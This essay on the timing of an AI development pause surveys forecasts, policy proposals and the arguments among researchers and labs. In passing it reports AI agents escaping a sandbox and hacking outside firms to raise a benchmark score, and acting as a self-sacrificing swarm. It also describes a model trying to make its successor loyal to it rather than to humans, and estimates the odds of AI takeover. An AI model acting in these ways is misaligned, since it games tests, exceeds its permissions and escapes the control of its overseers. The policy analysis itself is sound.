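# When to Pause AI Development: Now, Near Automated AI Research, or During an Intelligence Explosion

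## What a pause is and the three times it could begin

A pause in AI development is a temporary halt to work that makes the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, more capable. People can keep using existing models during the pause. A handful of companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build frontier models. Supporters mostly want a pause because methods for making AI systems safe and controllable lag behind the systems themselves, and they expect extra time to help. They disagree about when to start. Some would pause now, others when AI is about to take over the research that produces better AI, and others only once that process is already running.

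In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In July 2026 over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies (more than 1,300 by the count of the Institute for Progress, a think tank) signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI.

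### Pausing, pacing and withdrawing a model

In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, suggests that a government could order companies to spend all their computing power on inference, which means running finished models for outside customers. Companies would then have none left to train stronger models. The rule would have small gaps, since companies might stockpile training data beforehand and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. A strict version would also block safety research that needs computing power, because any machine not serving customers would have to sit idle. The group would like to set some capacity aside for safety work, but it doubts that a regulator could easily tell safety research from research that makes models stronger.

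A company can also pause by itself, as OpenAI has. In July 2026 it disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The argument about timing is mostly about a larger pause, because a lab that stops alone changes little except who is in front, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). A credible pause would need several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to settle what ends the pause, who decides, and what triggers it,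 which is the subject of most of the disagreement over timing.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier models without stopping it. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would have companies spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they must publish, which leaves 5 percent for improving models. Another would bar companies from using any model in AI research until about nine months after it finished training. The group counts a temporary pause as the simplest kind of pacing, and the two are close, since raising the customers' share from 70 to 100 percent would turn the slowdown into a halt.

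The Institute for Progress calls "pacing" vague. Under its own version, companies would move resources out of the riskiest automated research once they crossed a set threshold, and AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Several of the same researchers also worry that pacing could amount to a pause. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that this may happen if governments lack the technology to verify what rivals do with their chips. Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis have all suggested that they would support managing the pace of AI, and the vagueness of the term probably makes that easier.

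Pausing training is separate from withdrawing a deployed model. A company can withdraw a model while training its successor at full speed, and a pause on training leaves a dangerous model running unless somebody also switches it off. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a company that catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to the current one instead of to humans. The group thinks slowing down would probably help, but that the company really needs to withdraw the current model and wait until it has good safeguards.

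### Recursive self-improvement and its milestones

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces stronger AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster or better. Takeoff, or the intelligence explosion, is the period of rapid progress that this loop may cause. In the full form of recursive self-improvement that Anthropic describes, an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Partial forms come earlier, and Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the process has no single starting point.

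How much the loop speeds things up depends on what humans still have to do. Suppose AI does nine tenths of the work instantly and people do the last tenth at their old speed. The work then gets done ten times faster, and making the AI better at its nine tenths can't speed it up further. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic already encountered it when its model Claude began producing more code and human review of that code became the new bottleneck. So forecasters pay close attention to which human tasks will be automated last.

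The AI Futures Project defines several milestones in AI development, and two of them matter most for the timing of a pause. The Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The choice is hypothetical, so a company can reach this point without firing anyone. It also concerns only coding, so humans may still be choosing which experiments to run. Top-expert-dominating AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Between these two milestones is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which appears in the group's newest forecasts. At that point, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

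In an example from August 2026, the AI Futures Project puts about 18 months between the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI if development runs at full speed. The group said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed, so the number is better treated as a working figure than as a forecast. In the same example, going through those 18 months at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that AI systems irreversibly take over, and strict limits on risk lower that to around 40 percent. Even a reader who doubts both percentages can see why people who think this way want to spend extra time somewhere in that period.

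An early pause begins now, or as soon as governments and companies can arrange it, whatever AI can do by then. A threshold pause begins when AI is about to automate AI research, in practice around the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing is worthwhile from roughly that point, but its members split over whether to begin sooner. In August, some thought starting immediately would be clearly good in expectation, while others rated it neutral or weakly good. A takeoff pause begins after AI has started to speed up its own improvement but before top-expert-dominating AI. It may be a sharp slowdown instead of a complete halt. Threshold and takeoff pauses are both late pauses, because both begin only once AI reaches a certain level.

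These labels overlap. AI already speeds up AI research to some degree, so a pause tomorrow would be a takeoff pause if the term is taken literally. People who want to wait for takeoff usually mean a later stage, when AI systems do most of the research.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. Claude is also very good at running experiments when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a small AI training program to speed up. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup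 in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

Models are weaker at deciding what to try next, which researchers call research taste. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for the best model of April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time, so the models are further from parity with humans than the first result suggests.

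It is harder to establish whether any of this makes AI itself improve faster. The most direct evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic. Its team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimate of the pace is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.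 As recently as August, according to the Institute for Progress, the research group Epoch AI saw no speedup in its own benchmarking. Still, METR's team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The METR assessment led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts quickly and substantially. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) found little reason to change anything. But on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless somebody substantially and deliberately slows development. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35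 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. They read METR's figures as implying that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speedup so soon at less than 4 percent.

Lifland and colleagues reached the new date by several methods, which do not agree very well. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid 2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's figures, gives a median of February 2027. They name the METR report as the biggest single influence on their change of mind, so the new date depends heavily on one assessment of one company. Mowshowitz thinks they have moved somewhat too far, and puts the chance of a Superhuman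 AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, but "not so far under".

The November numbers also do not fit well with the 18 months. The end of 2027 is less than fourteen months after 10 November 2026. Anyone who gives top-expert-dominating AI a roughly even chance of arriving in that time, and who does not think companies had already reached the Automated Coder by November, must also think that the gap between the two milestones at full speed could easily be shorter than 18 months.

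### How far apart "now" and "at the threshold" are

If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the Automated Coder presumably comes no later, since a company that can do without the best human researchers can also do without its programmers. An early pause and a threshold pause would then begin within about a year of each other, perhaps within a few months. The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could impose a domestic pause with little setup, but an international one would take time to negotiate. Even if people started arranging an international pause today, it might only take effect around the threshold.

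The threshold may already have been crossed, depending on whose threshold one uses. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

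This has led some people to favor stopping soon. Lifland and colleagues call it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially pace frontier development if their forecast is right. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, by Mowshowitz's account, wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. OpenAI has been less specific, placing the need to pace "at some point in the future" in its endorsement of the July letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In August the forecasters' median dates for the Automated Coder still ranged from 2027 to 2030. If the forecasters have overreacted and a date near 2030 is right, an early pause would again begin years before a threshold pause.

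A difference of months can still matter a great deal if those are the months in which AI becomes dangerous. The three camps disagree about how much more a month of safety research achieves when researchers have stronger models to study and work with. They also disagree about whether anyone would recognise the threshold in time to act. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure, which would make the threshold harder to recognise. Other disagreements are about whether stopping gets harder as businesses and armies come to depend on AI, and how safely anyone could keep the more dangerous models that would exist by the time of a late pause. The camps also differ on what would build up during a pause, such as unused computing power and the progress of rivals who did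 not stop, and on whether the world could pause a second time.

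## The case for pausing as soon as possible

People who would pause AI development later often agree with people who would pause now about how dangerous AI could become, so the case for an early pause consists largely of answers to reasons for waiting. Katja Grace, a researcher best known for surveying AI experts about the future of their field, published a short version of this case in mid-2026, and it set off a long argument among people who work on AI safety. She answers four common reasons for waiting with a counterclaim each, and thinks only that the counterclaims are at least as likely to be true as the reasons.

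### Four reasons for waiting, and Grace's answers

Grace argues against waiting until the last possible moment to pause, because nobody can halt AI development at the exact second they decide to, and models would keep getting more dangerous while it was being stopped. Many people would wait because stronger models should make better research assistants and better objects of study than today's, so each month of a pause would achieve the most if it started as late as possible. Grace doesn't dispute the value of stronger models.

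How much this matters depends on how long it takes to stop, and Grace's readers disagreed about that. One described a slow process in which advocates build support among the public and policymakers, experts work out how to track chips, countries negotiate, the talks fail, they negotiate again, and the final agreement takes effect two years later. Another thought a crude stop would be quick, since the US government had just used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models and could also order the big American labs to stop and settle the details later. Both may be right, because the first was describing an international pause and the second a domestic one. But if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, an agreement on the slow schedule would take effect after that.

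Others worry that an early pause would use up limited political support for pausing, which Grace calls "pausing credit". If politics will tolerate only a few months of pause in total, using them now would leave none for when a pause matters most. Grace expects an early pause to increase support instead. She argues that many people don't back a pause because they think it's impossible, and that seeing one happen would change their minds. An early pause would also leave behind a working system for pausing again. She would rather the world not attempt its most important action for the first time when everything depends on it.

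A related worry is that if governments pause AI at great expense with no disaster in sight, the public might turn against AI safety in general. Grace thinks the public already dislikes AI a good deal and tolerates it because people believe nobody can stop technology. She thinks seeing institutions steer AI would make people more active. One reader doubted that the public dislikes AI, pointing out that AI apps have topped the app store charts for years. But people can resent where AI is heading and still use a chatbot every day, so the apps' popularity is weak evidence of how voters would react to a pause.

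The last reason for waiting is that the models aren't dangerous yet. Grace replies that some of them seem somewhat dangerous, that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest ones are, and that they are improving very fast. By the time everyone is confident of the danger, it is much too late to start organising. OpenAI's disclosure about its escaped agents, which came soon afterwards, fits her description rather well, because the escape was a real failure of control but a long way from a catastrophe. Even one reader who wanted a pause right away was 99 percent confident that the models then under government restriction couldn't end civilisation.

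### Losing the ability to stop

Grace's argument about braking assumes that a pause would take time but remain achievable. Other advocates of an early pause think our ability to pause is declining. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026) responds to people who want to wait for human-level AI, which he defines as AI that can do most jobs as well as or better than skilled humans. That is well past the Automated Coder, so his arguments count most strongly against waiting for a late stage of takeoff, and somewhat less against a threshold pause.

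He expects the money at stake to make stopping much harder by then. He also thinks a pause would become harder to police. AI good enough to speed up safety research can speed up capabilities research too, and probably by more, because capability gains are easy to measure and AI tends to be best at tasks with measurable results. If one person with the latest model can do work that once took a team of PhDs, inspectors have far more places to look. His image of someone doing this in a garage is probably too pessimistic about the largest training runs, which need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. It is more plausible for the discovery of better algorithms, which can let developers do more with existing chips.

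Dickens also doubts that companies will judge fairly when to stop. Some developers say they need to stay in front so that they can use their lead to work on safety at the end, a lead being the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. At that point, a company can continue, with some unknown chance of killing everyone, or it can stop and lose most of its expected profit, knowing that a competitor might cause the disaster anyway. Dickens can't see a company assessing the risk rationally under that pressure. And if AI has already replaced a lot of human labour by then, society may have changed so much that today's plans no longer apply.

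He gives one substantial argument against his own position. If AI takes people's jobs, people will dislike it much more, and that could create enough political will to outweigh the economic incentive to continue. He hopes this happens but doesn't want to rely on it. He also concedes that "as soon as possible" might mean "at human level", because winning political support and writing the rules takes so long.

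Other people who want to stop now compare AI development to a train running towards a cliff. In the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's version, the vehicle is heading into a bank of fog that may or may not hide a cliff. They fear the fog because the familiar trends in AI progress, such as the steady gains from larger training runs, don't measure danger and might break. A much better learning algorithm could turn a system that still needs a lot of supervision into one that its makers aren't sure they can shut down. Nobody has a full list of the abilities that would make a system dangerous either. A list of known dangers such as bioweapons and hacking includes only what people have already thought of, and a far more capable system could defeat us in ways we didn't predict, as a far better chess player would.

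Advocates of pausing now argue that a plan to wait until the last safe moment needs three things to go right. People have to recognize that moment, pause before it passes, and make sure that nobody removes the means to pause in the meantime. If each had an independent 70 percent chance, the whole plan would work about one time in three. The real chances surely aren't independent, since a government that takes AI seriously would do better on all of them. Pausing now also needs several things to go right, including an agreement between the US and China and some way of making it last, but it doesn't depend on anyone identifying the last safe moment.

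The people running AI companies may have less control than their titles suggest. Several have said they fear what they are building and would slow down if they could. One of Grace's readers worried that progress will gain its own momentum as AI takes over more of its own development, and thought this might already have happened. Another expected campaigning for a pause to become much harder once AI can flood the internet with persuasive articles against one. A third asked a chatbot for a comment that would please AI safety readers but lead a casual reader to the opposite conclusion, and the chatbot wrote one and explained how it worked.

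### Too early and too late

All of these arguments rest on the claim that the world can recover from pausing too early but not from pausing too late. Pausing a year early would delay the benefits of better AI by a year, but if the pause comes a year late, AI systems may already be beyond anyone's control. Since no one knows the right date, it makes sense to lean towards pausing early.

Even a small reduction in the risk of losing control of AI can justify a pause. For someone who thinks losing control would be a thousand times as bad as losing a year of AI progress, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing control by more than a tenth of a percentage point. In the AI Futures Project's August example, strict limits on risk during takeoff lowered the chance of an AI takeover by about 35 percentage points. Someone who thinks that figure is greatly exaggerated could still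 expect a reduction far larger than a tenth of a point.

But the pause has to lower the chance, not only delay the danger. If researchers and governments achieve nothing during the year, the world meets the same systems a year later with the same odds. People would have gained a year of ordinary life, which has some value, but much less than the sum above suggests. So the asymmetry supports an early pause only to the extent that starting early changes what happens later. An early start could give safety research more time or give governments time to prepare. It could also be the only way to be sure of stopping at all, as in the arguments that the means of stopping are slow and getting weaker.

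An early pause also leaves a larger safety margin if someone cheats. A company or country that broke the pause would have further to go before it built something catastrophic, so the others would have more time to catch it. If the pause began just before AI became dangerous, a single violation might be enough to cause a catastrophe. An early pause would have this advantage even if everyone knew exactly when AI would become dangerous.

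The rest of the argument depends on the date being uncertain. If everyone knew that AI would become dangerous in 2031 and not before, there would be little reason to stop in 2026, except that stopping takes time. Grace and the others seem right to treat the date as uncertain, given how far apart the AI Futures Project's forecasters were in August and how quickly they changed their forecasts in November.

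The argument also assumes that an early pause doesn't use up a later one, which is much shakier. Suppose the world will only ever manage one pause, of about six months. If it uses that pause now, development will restart and enter the dangerous period with no way to pause again. Pausing too early would then lead to the same irreversible loss as pausing too late, so the asymmetry would disappear. Supporters of an early pause can respond in two ways. They can argue, as Grace does, that one pause makes the next one easier. Or they can call for an open-ended pause that lasts until researchers know how to build safe systems, which would make a second pause unnecessary. People use the same slogan for a six-month pause now and an indefinite pause now, but these are quite different proposals.

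One of Grace's critics argued that pausing too early could mean losing the benefits of AI permanently, because once governments set up an agency to prevent something, the agency has no incentive ever to allow it. The critic's example was nuclear power. This is a fair objection to an indefinite pause, but it probably matters less than the risk of extinction, which is irreversible, while a later government could abolish the agency. Anyone who fears both an everlasting pause and one that collapses after a few months has to decide which is more likely, because the political conditions that would produce one would tend to rule out the other.

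### The AI Futures Project's position in December 2026

In August, the AI Futures Project was still split over whether a pause should start immediately, but after shortening its forecasts in November, it clearly supported an early one. It was responding to a 30 November essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours slowing frontier AI development but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

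Eli Lifland (2026) replied for the group the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, arguing that the US should pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious. He says the US should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It should resume only if the talks fail and China's leadership seems determined to race to superintelligence regardless. Even then, it should go as slowly as it can without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down. His aim is to prevent anyone from building AI that could end humanity until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

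Lifland names two models for the deal. One is the group's own Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The other is a proposal from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the US and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people could keep using today's safe applications. Much of the proposal is about verification because the two countries don't trust each other.

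The disagreement with Amodei is largely about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland reads Amodei as thinking that a slowdown within the US could make the risk very small. The AI Futures Project thinks this would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI helping on the research. If it does take many years, an agreement with China is necessary, and it makes sense to start arranging one immediately. If Amodei is right that the problem is much closer to a solution, the American lead may provide enough time.

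The group doesn't think gentler measures would be enough, because it estimates that they would delay AI progress by only days to months. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and top-expert-dominating AI by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version, which would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks if kept up throughout takeoff. Anthropic has also decided to put off pretraining its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text) by six weeks. The estimated delay from this is two to three days, since other research continues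 in the meantime, though Lifland suspects that this figure is slightly too low. All these estimates are medians of wide distributions from the group's own model, but they would have to be too low by a very large factor for such measures to add up to years of delay.

The plan is probably weakest in the period after the US pauses and before it reaches an agreement with China. The US lead shrinks during that time, and a Chinese government that wanted to catch up would have good reason to prolong the talks indefinitely. One of Grace's readers thought the US would have the leverage instead, because it could threaten to restart if China didn't negotiate. That threat is most convincing early in the pause, while the US still has a lead.

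### Objections to Grace's case

Several people complained that it's unclear what "pause now" would stop. It could mean a ban on training runs above a certain size, a moratorium on new data centres, or a rule against models that beat today's on coding tests. Politicians might also pass a different pause from the one safety researchers have in mind, for example by exempting the National Security Agency. One critic considered a pause on public releases alone worse than useless, because companies would go on developing stronger models in private and outsiders could no longer examine them. Others asked what would end the pause.

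A defender of Grace replied that her post was meant to ask people who favour a later pause whether they have a good reason not to carry out their preferred version now, and wasn't meant as a proposal. This argument works against anyone whose only objection is the date, but it doesn't help someone decide whether the benefits of a particular pause outweigh its drawbacks, which depends on the details. Campaigners add that nobody can time a political demand precisely, and that anyone who wants a pause at any date has to start asking for one today. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written at length about AI takeoff, would prefer an international pause in two years to one now, but he accepts that quibbling about dates could do harm if it makes a pause less likely.

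A more damaging objection is that Grace conflates two kinds of pause. According to one critic, people who talk about a budget of a few months are nearly always thinking of a single country or company stopping while its rivals continue. Its lead over those rivals limits how long it can stop. The critic knew of nobody who believed that an international pause was feasible but could last only a few months. Grace's reply about credit, that using it creates more, makes sense for political will but not for a lead, which shrinks with every month of stopping and isn't restored by practice. A unilateral pause might also slow the rivals if they depend on copying the leader's models, though probably not enough to keep the gap from closing. So Grace's case is much stronger for an international pause than for an American one, but an international pause is harder to arrange quickly.

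The final objection is that a pause while the risk is still low could discredit the next one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that if it were up to him the world would pause immediately. He was less sure about a partial pause, partly because he feared its advocates would seem to have raised a false alarm. Davidson thinks that stopping shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful, and that the public might refuse to pause again after seeing no concrete result. One of Grace's readers thought an early pause was about equally likely to help or hurt the chances of a later one.

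The usual answer is that this objection was reasonable in 2023 but no longer is. AI now writes most of the leading labs' code and has recently hacked outside companies, so supporters of a pause in 2026 could use these developments to justify it. Researchers would also have far more capable models to work with than they had in 2023, which weakens the charge that a pause would produce nothing useful. But this also suggests that Davidson was right to want to wait in 2023, and he could make the same argument for waiting in 2026.

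## The case for pausing at a capability threshold

Davidson would rather wait, but anyone who prefers a later pause has to say what should trigger it. The usual proposal is that governments or companies decide in advance which abilities make a model too dangerous to improve without better safeguards, and stop when a model shows those abilities. In 2023 people in AI safety called this a conditional pause, to distinguish it from the Future of Life Institute's call for an immediate pause. In 2026 the condition they discuss most is that AI is about to automate AI research.

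### Conditional pauses in 2023

The 2023 proposal was for regulation based on standard tests. A company would have to stop improving its models once one of them reached a set level of danger, with some margin for error, and could start again only after showing good evidence that the danger wouldn't arise. One suggested test was whether a model could copy itself onto other computers and keep running without help. The company might have to stop when its model could complete 80 percent of the steps involved with 80 percent reliability. Regulators would judge each model after training, whereas the open letter would have kept companies from training it.

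Supporters thought pausing at a capability threshold was better than stopping immediately, partly because researchers would have stronger models to study during the pause. They also expected the pause to last longer, since evidence of danger builds up as models improve and political will should grow with it. They expected less opposition, because almost everyone can agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and companies wouldn't have to give up anything they were already doing. Before the pause, people would also learn from experience how others misuse AI.

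The same supporters conceded that an immediate pause is easier to explain and harder for companies to game. It also avoids the risk of missing the dangerous moment. To address that risk, they proposed setting the limit low, for instance by stopping as soon as a model passed ten of the self-copying tasks. This would probably work, but lowering the limit makes a conditional pause more like the early pause they argued against.

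Karnofsky would have paused immediately if it were up to him, but he promoted conditional commitments because he thought far more people would accept them. He was working on responsible scaling policies, in which a company states which abilities would require which protections and promises to stop if the protections aren't ready. People could support such a policy even if they think catastrophe is remote, expect to solve the problems in time, or worry mostly about falling behind other countries. They wouldn't have to agree that unready protections are the only reason to stop. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which matters because a conditional pause lets both companies continue until the condition is met.

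A writer for Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, wanted AI development to start slowing down in 2023 and slow down more later. Ideally, developers would make their models slightly bigger, stop to test them and think, and repeat this all the way to transformative AI. But the writer thought the most important pause would come just before anyone trained a model that could "obsolete humans entirely", and would last as long as alignment research needed. An earlier pause would be valuable mostly as preparation for that one.

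The writer wasn't sure that the letter calling for a six-month pause would help with this preparation. OpenAI may have been the only company that could train anything stronger than GPT-4 within six months, in which case the pause would have restricted only OpenAI while its rivals caught up. OpenAI might then have responded with an even larger training run than it had planned. The writer was much more enthusiastic about outside audits of every new generation of models.

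Critics in 2023 were already worried about how long diplomacy takes. Nuclear arms talks can take years to begin and then last another three or four, and climate treaties can take a decade or more. One critic had proposed a pause starting in two years and thought a conditional pause might begin sooner, since models could trigger the remaining alarms before then. That is a good reason to make the pause conditional, but negotiations shouldn't be delayed, because a threshold won't stop anyone if models reach it before there is an agreement.

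### Thresholds for automated research

The Institute for Progress applies the same idea to automated research in its "if-then" version of pacing. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the government identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, then set the thresholds. A company that crossed one would have incentives to serve more customers, build applications like AlphaFold (DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes), or work on making AI safer and society better able to withstand it.

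They worry that faster research could cause three problems. Attackers might gain new abilities, such as designing viruses, before anyone had built defences. Companies' systems for monitoring and controlling their models might fall further behind the models. And a company whose internal models were far ahead of everyone else's could gain a dangerous amount of power.

The if-then form could also help people compromise, because much of the disagreement about pacing comes from different forecasts. Fully automated research might make AI improve much faster, or it might only keep AI improving at today's rate, because computing power runs short and good ideas get harder to find. Someone who expects the second outcome loses little by agreeing to a limit that applies only if progress becomes extremely fast, while someone who expects an intelligence explosion gets a limit when they most want one.

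This works only if the threshold measures what the two sides disagree about. A limit on how fast models improve would do that, but a limit on the share of research done by AI would not, because AI could do nearly all of the research without speeding it up much, and the sceptic would then be giving up something of value. Fist and colleagues don't settle on a number or a measure, and they leave open which activities the limits should cover and how long policymakers have to decide.

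They want the US government to prepare in the meantime. Among other measures, they recommend at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, and a prototype data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify. They chose measures that would be useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless. If nobody prepares and something goes wrong, they expect the public to demand action and politicians to respond crudely, for example with the proposed ban on AI data centres. That would slow AI research but also keep people from using the same computers for anything else.

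OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a more specific trigger based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. This is a conditional pause in the 2023 sense, and unlike many proposals it includes a condition for ending the pause.

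Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a simple limit on pre-training perplexity would be good but weaker than other kinds of pacing. One problem is that companies could game it, since a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still score terribly at predicting ordinary text. Pachocki himself points out that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture improvements made after pre-training.

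### The AI Futures Project's reasons for and against starting early

In August, the AI Futures Project was split over whether to start pacing before the Automated Coder. It listed five considerations, only two of which offer any support for waiting.

One argument for waiting until a threshold is that slowing down today would mostly lengthen the time before the Automated Coder and would lengthen takeoff less. If most of the danger lies in takeoff, that is a poor use of a slowdown. A slowdown that starts at the threshold can have a similar problem. A fixed limit on computing power for research gains most of its time while models are still relatively weak, but the group cares most about gaining time late in the intelligence explosion.

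The other possible reason to wait is the American lead over China. The group put it at about four to eight months in raw capability, but estimated that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the US stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. Slowing down early seems to use up some of that year. But American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so racing ahead might only mean that China steals better models. If companies slowed down and improved their security quickly, the US could end up with a larger lead by the time it mattered, so the lead may not be a reason to wait.

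The remaining considerations favour starting early. People who plan to wait may never act, because the government may change its mind, or because people may not agree that AI has reached the threshold until it has passed more dangerous ones. An early slowdown would also set a precedent and give officials practice. These arguments are close to Grace's case for pausing now, though not everyone who made them had accepted her conclusion.

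The group said its members disagreed partly because they had different forecasts for when the Automated Coder milestone would be reached. It also said that aggressive pacing should begin immediately if the milestone was very near. So by December the group could favour an early pause without giving up the threshold view, because it now expected the milestone much sooner.

Even in August, everyone in the group wanted to start moderate pacing right away for practice. They suggested requiring companies to devote 5 to 20 percent of their computing power to safety research and publish the results. Regulators could begin at the low end, where it would hardly matter if companies secretly used that entire share to improve their models.

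The AI Futures Project would ideally have limited risk instead of capability. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe in the coming months, and the government would cap that probability. The group's example was a cap of about 1 percent per month for each of three companies. Over 18 months that compounds to about 42 percent, close to the 40 percent chance of an AI takeover that the group gave for a slowdown with strict limits on risk. That is a very high risk for a regulator to permit. The US aviation regulator's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour.

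A risk limit would let companies move quickly when they had good evidence of safety, and it would reward them for choosing safer methods even when these were less efficient. But the risk estimates would be subjective, companies would press assessors to lower them, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. By December the group had decided that a risk limit was the wrong approach for now and preferred simple caps on the computing power used for AI research. The 2023 version of a conditional pause also depends on someone judging when a model is too dangerous, so it has some of the same weaknesses.

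### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

Dario Amodei wants companies to slow down, but not stop, during roughly the period that a threshold pause would cover. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing down made little sense to him in 2023, when he considered models too weak to learn much from. He changed his mind for two reasons. First, AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Second, OpenAI's escaped agents had worked together with fanatical devotion, even sacrificing themselves for the group. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

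His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and would examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
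- The US and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and had begun working with them by November. Amodei hopes slowing down could give alignment researchers an extra year or two before models become critically capable.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would include general measures to pace the frontier and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum that begins with things companies have done for years, such as using AI to filter data and make chips run more efficiently. He thinks the full form may soon be possible and that it would be dangerous for any company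 to attempt it.

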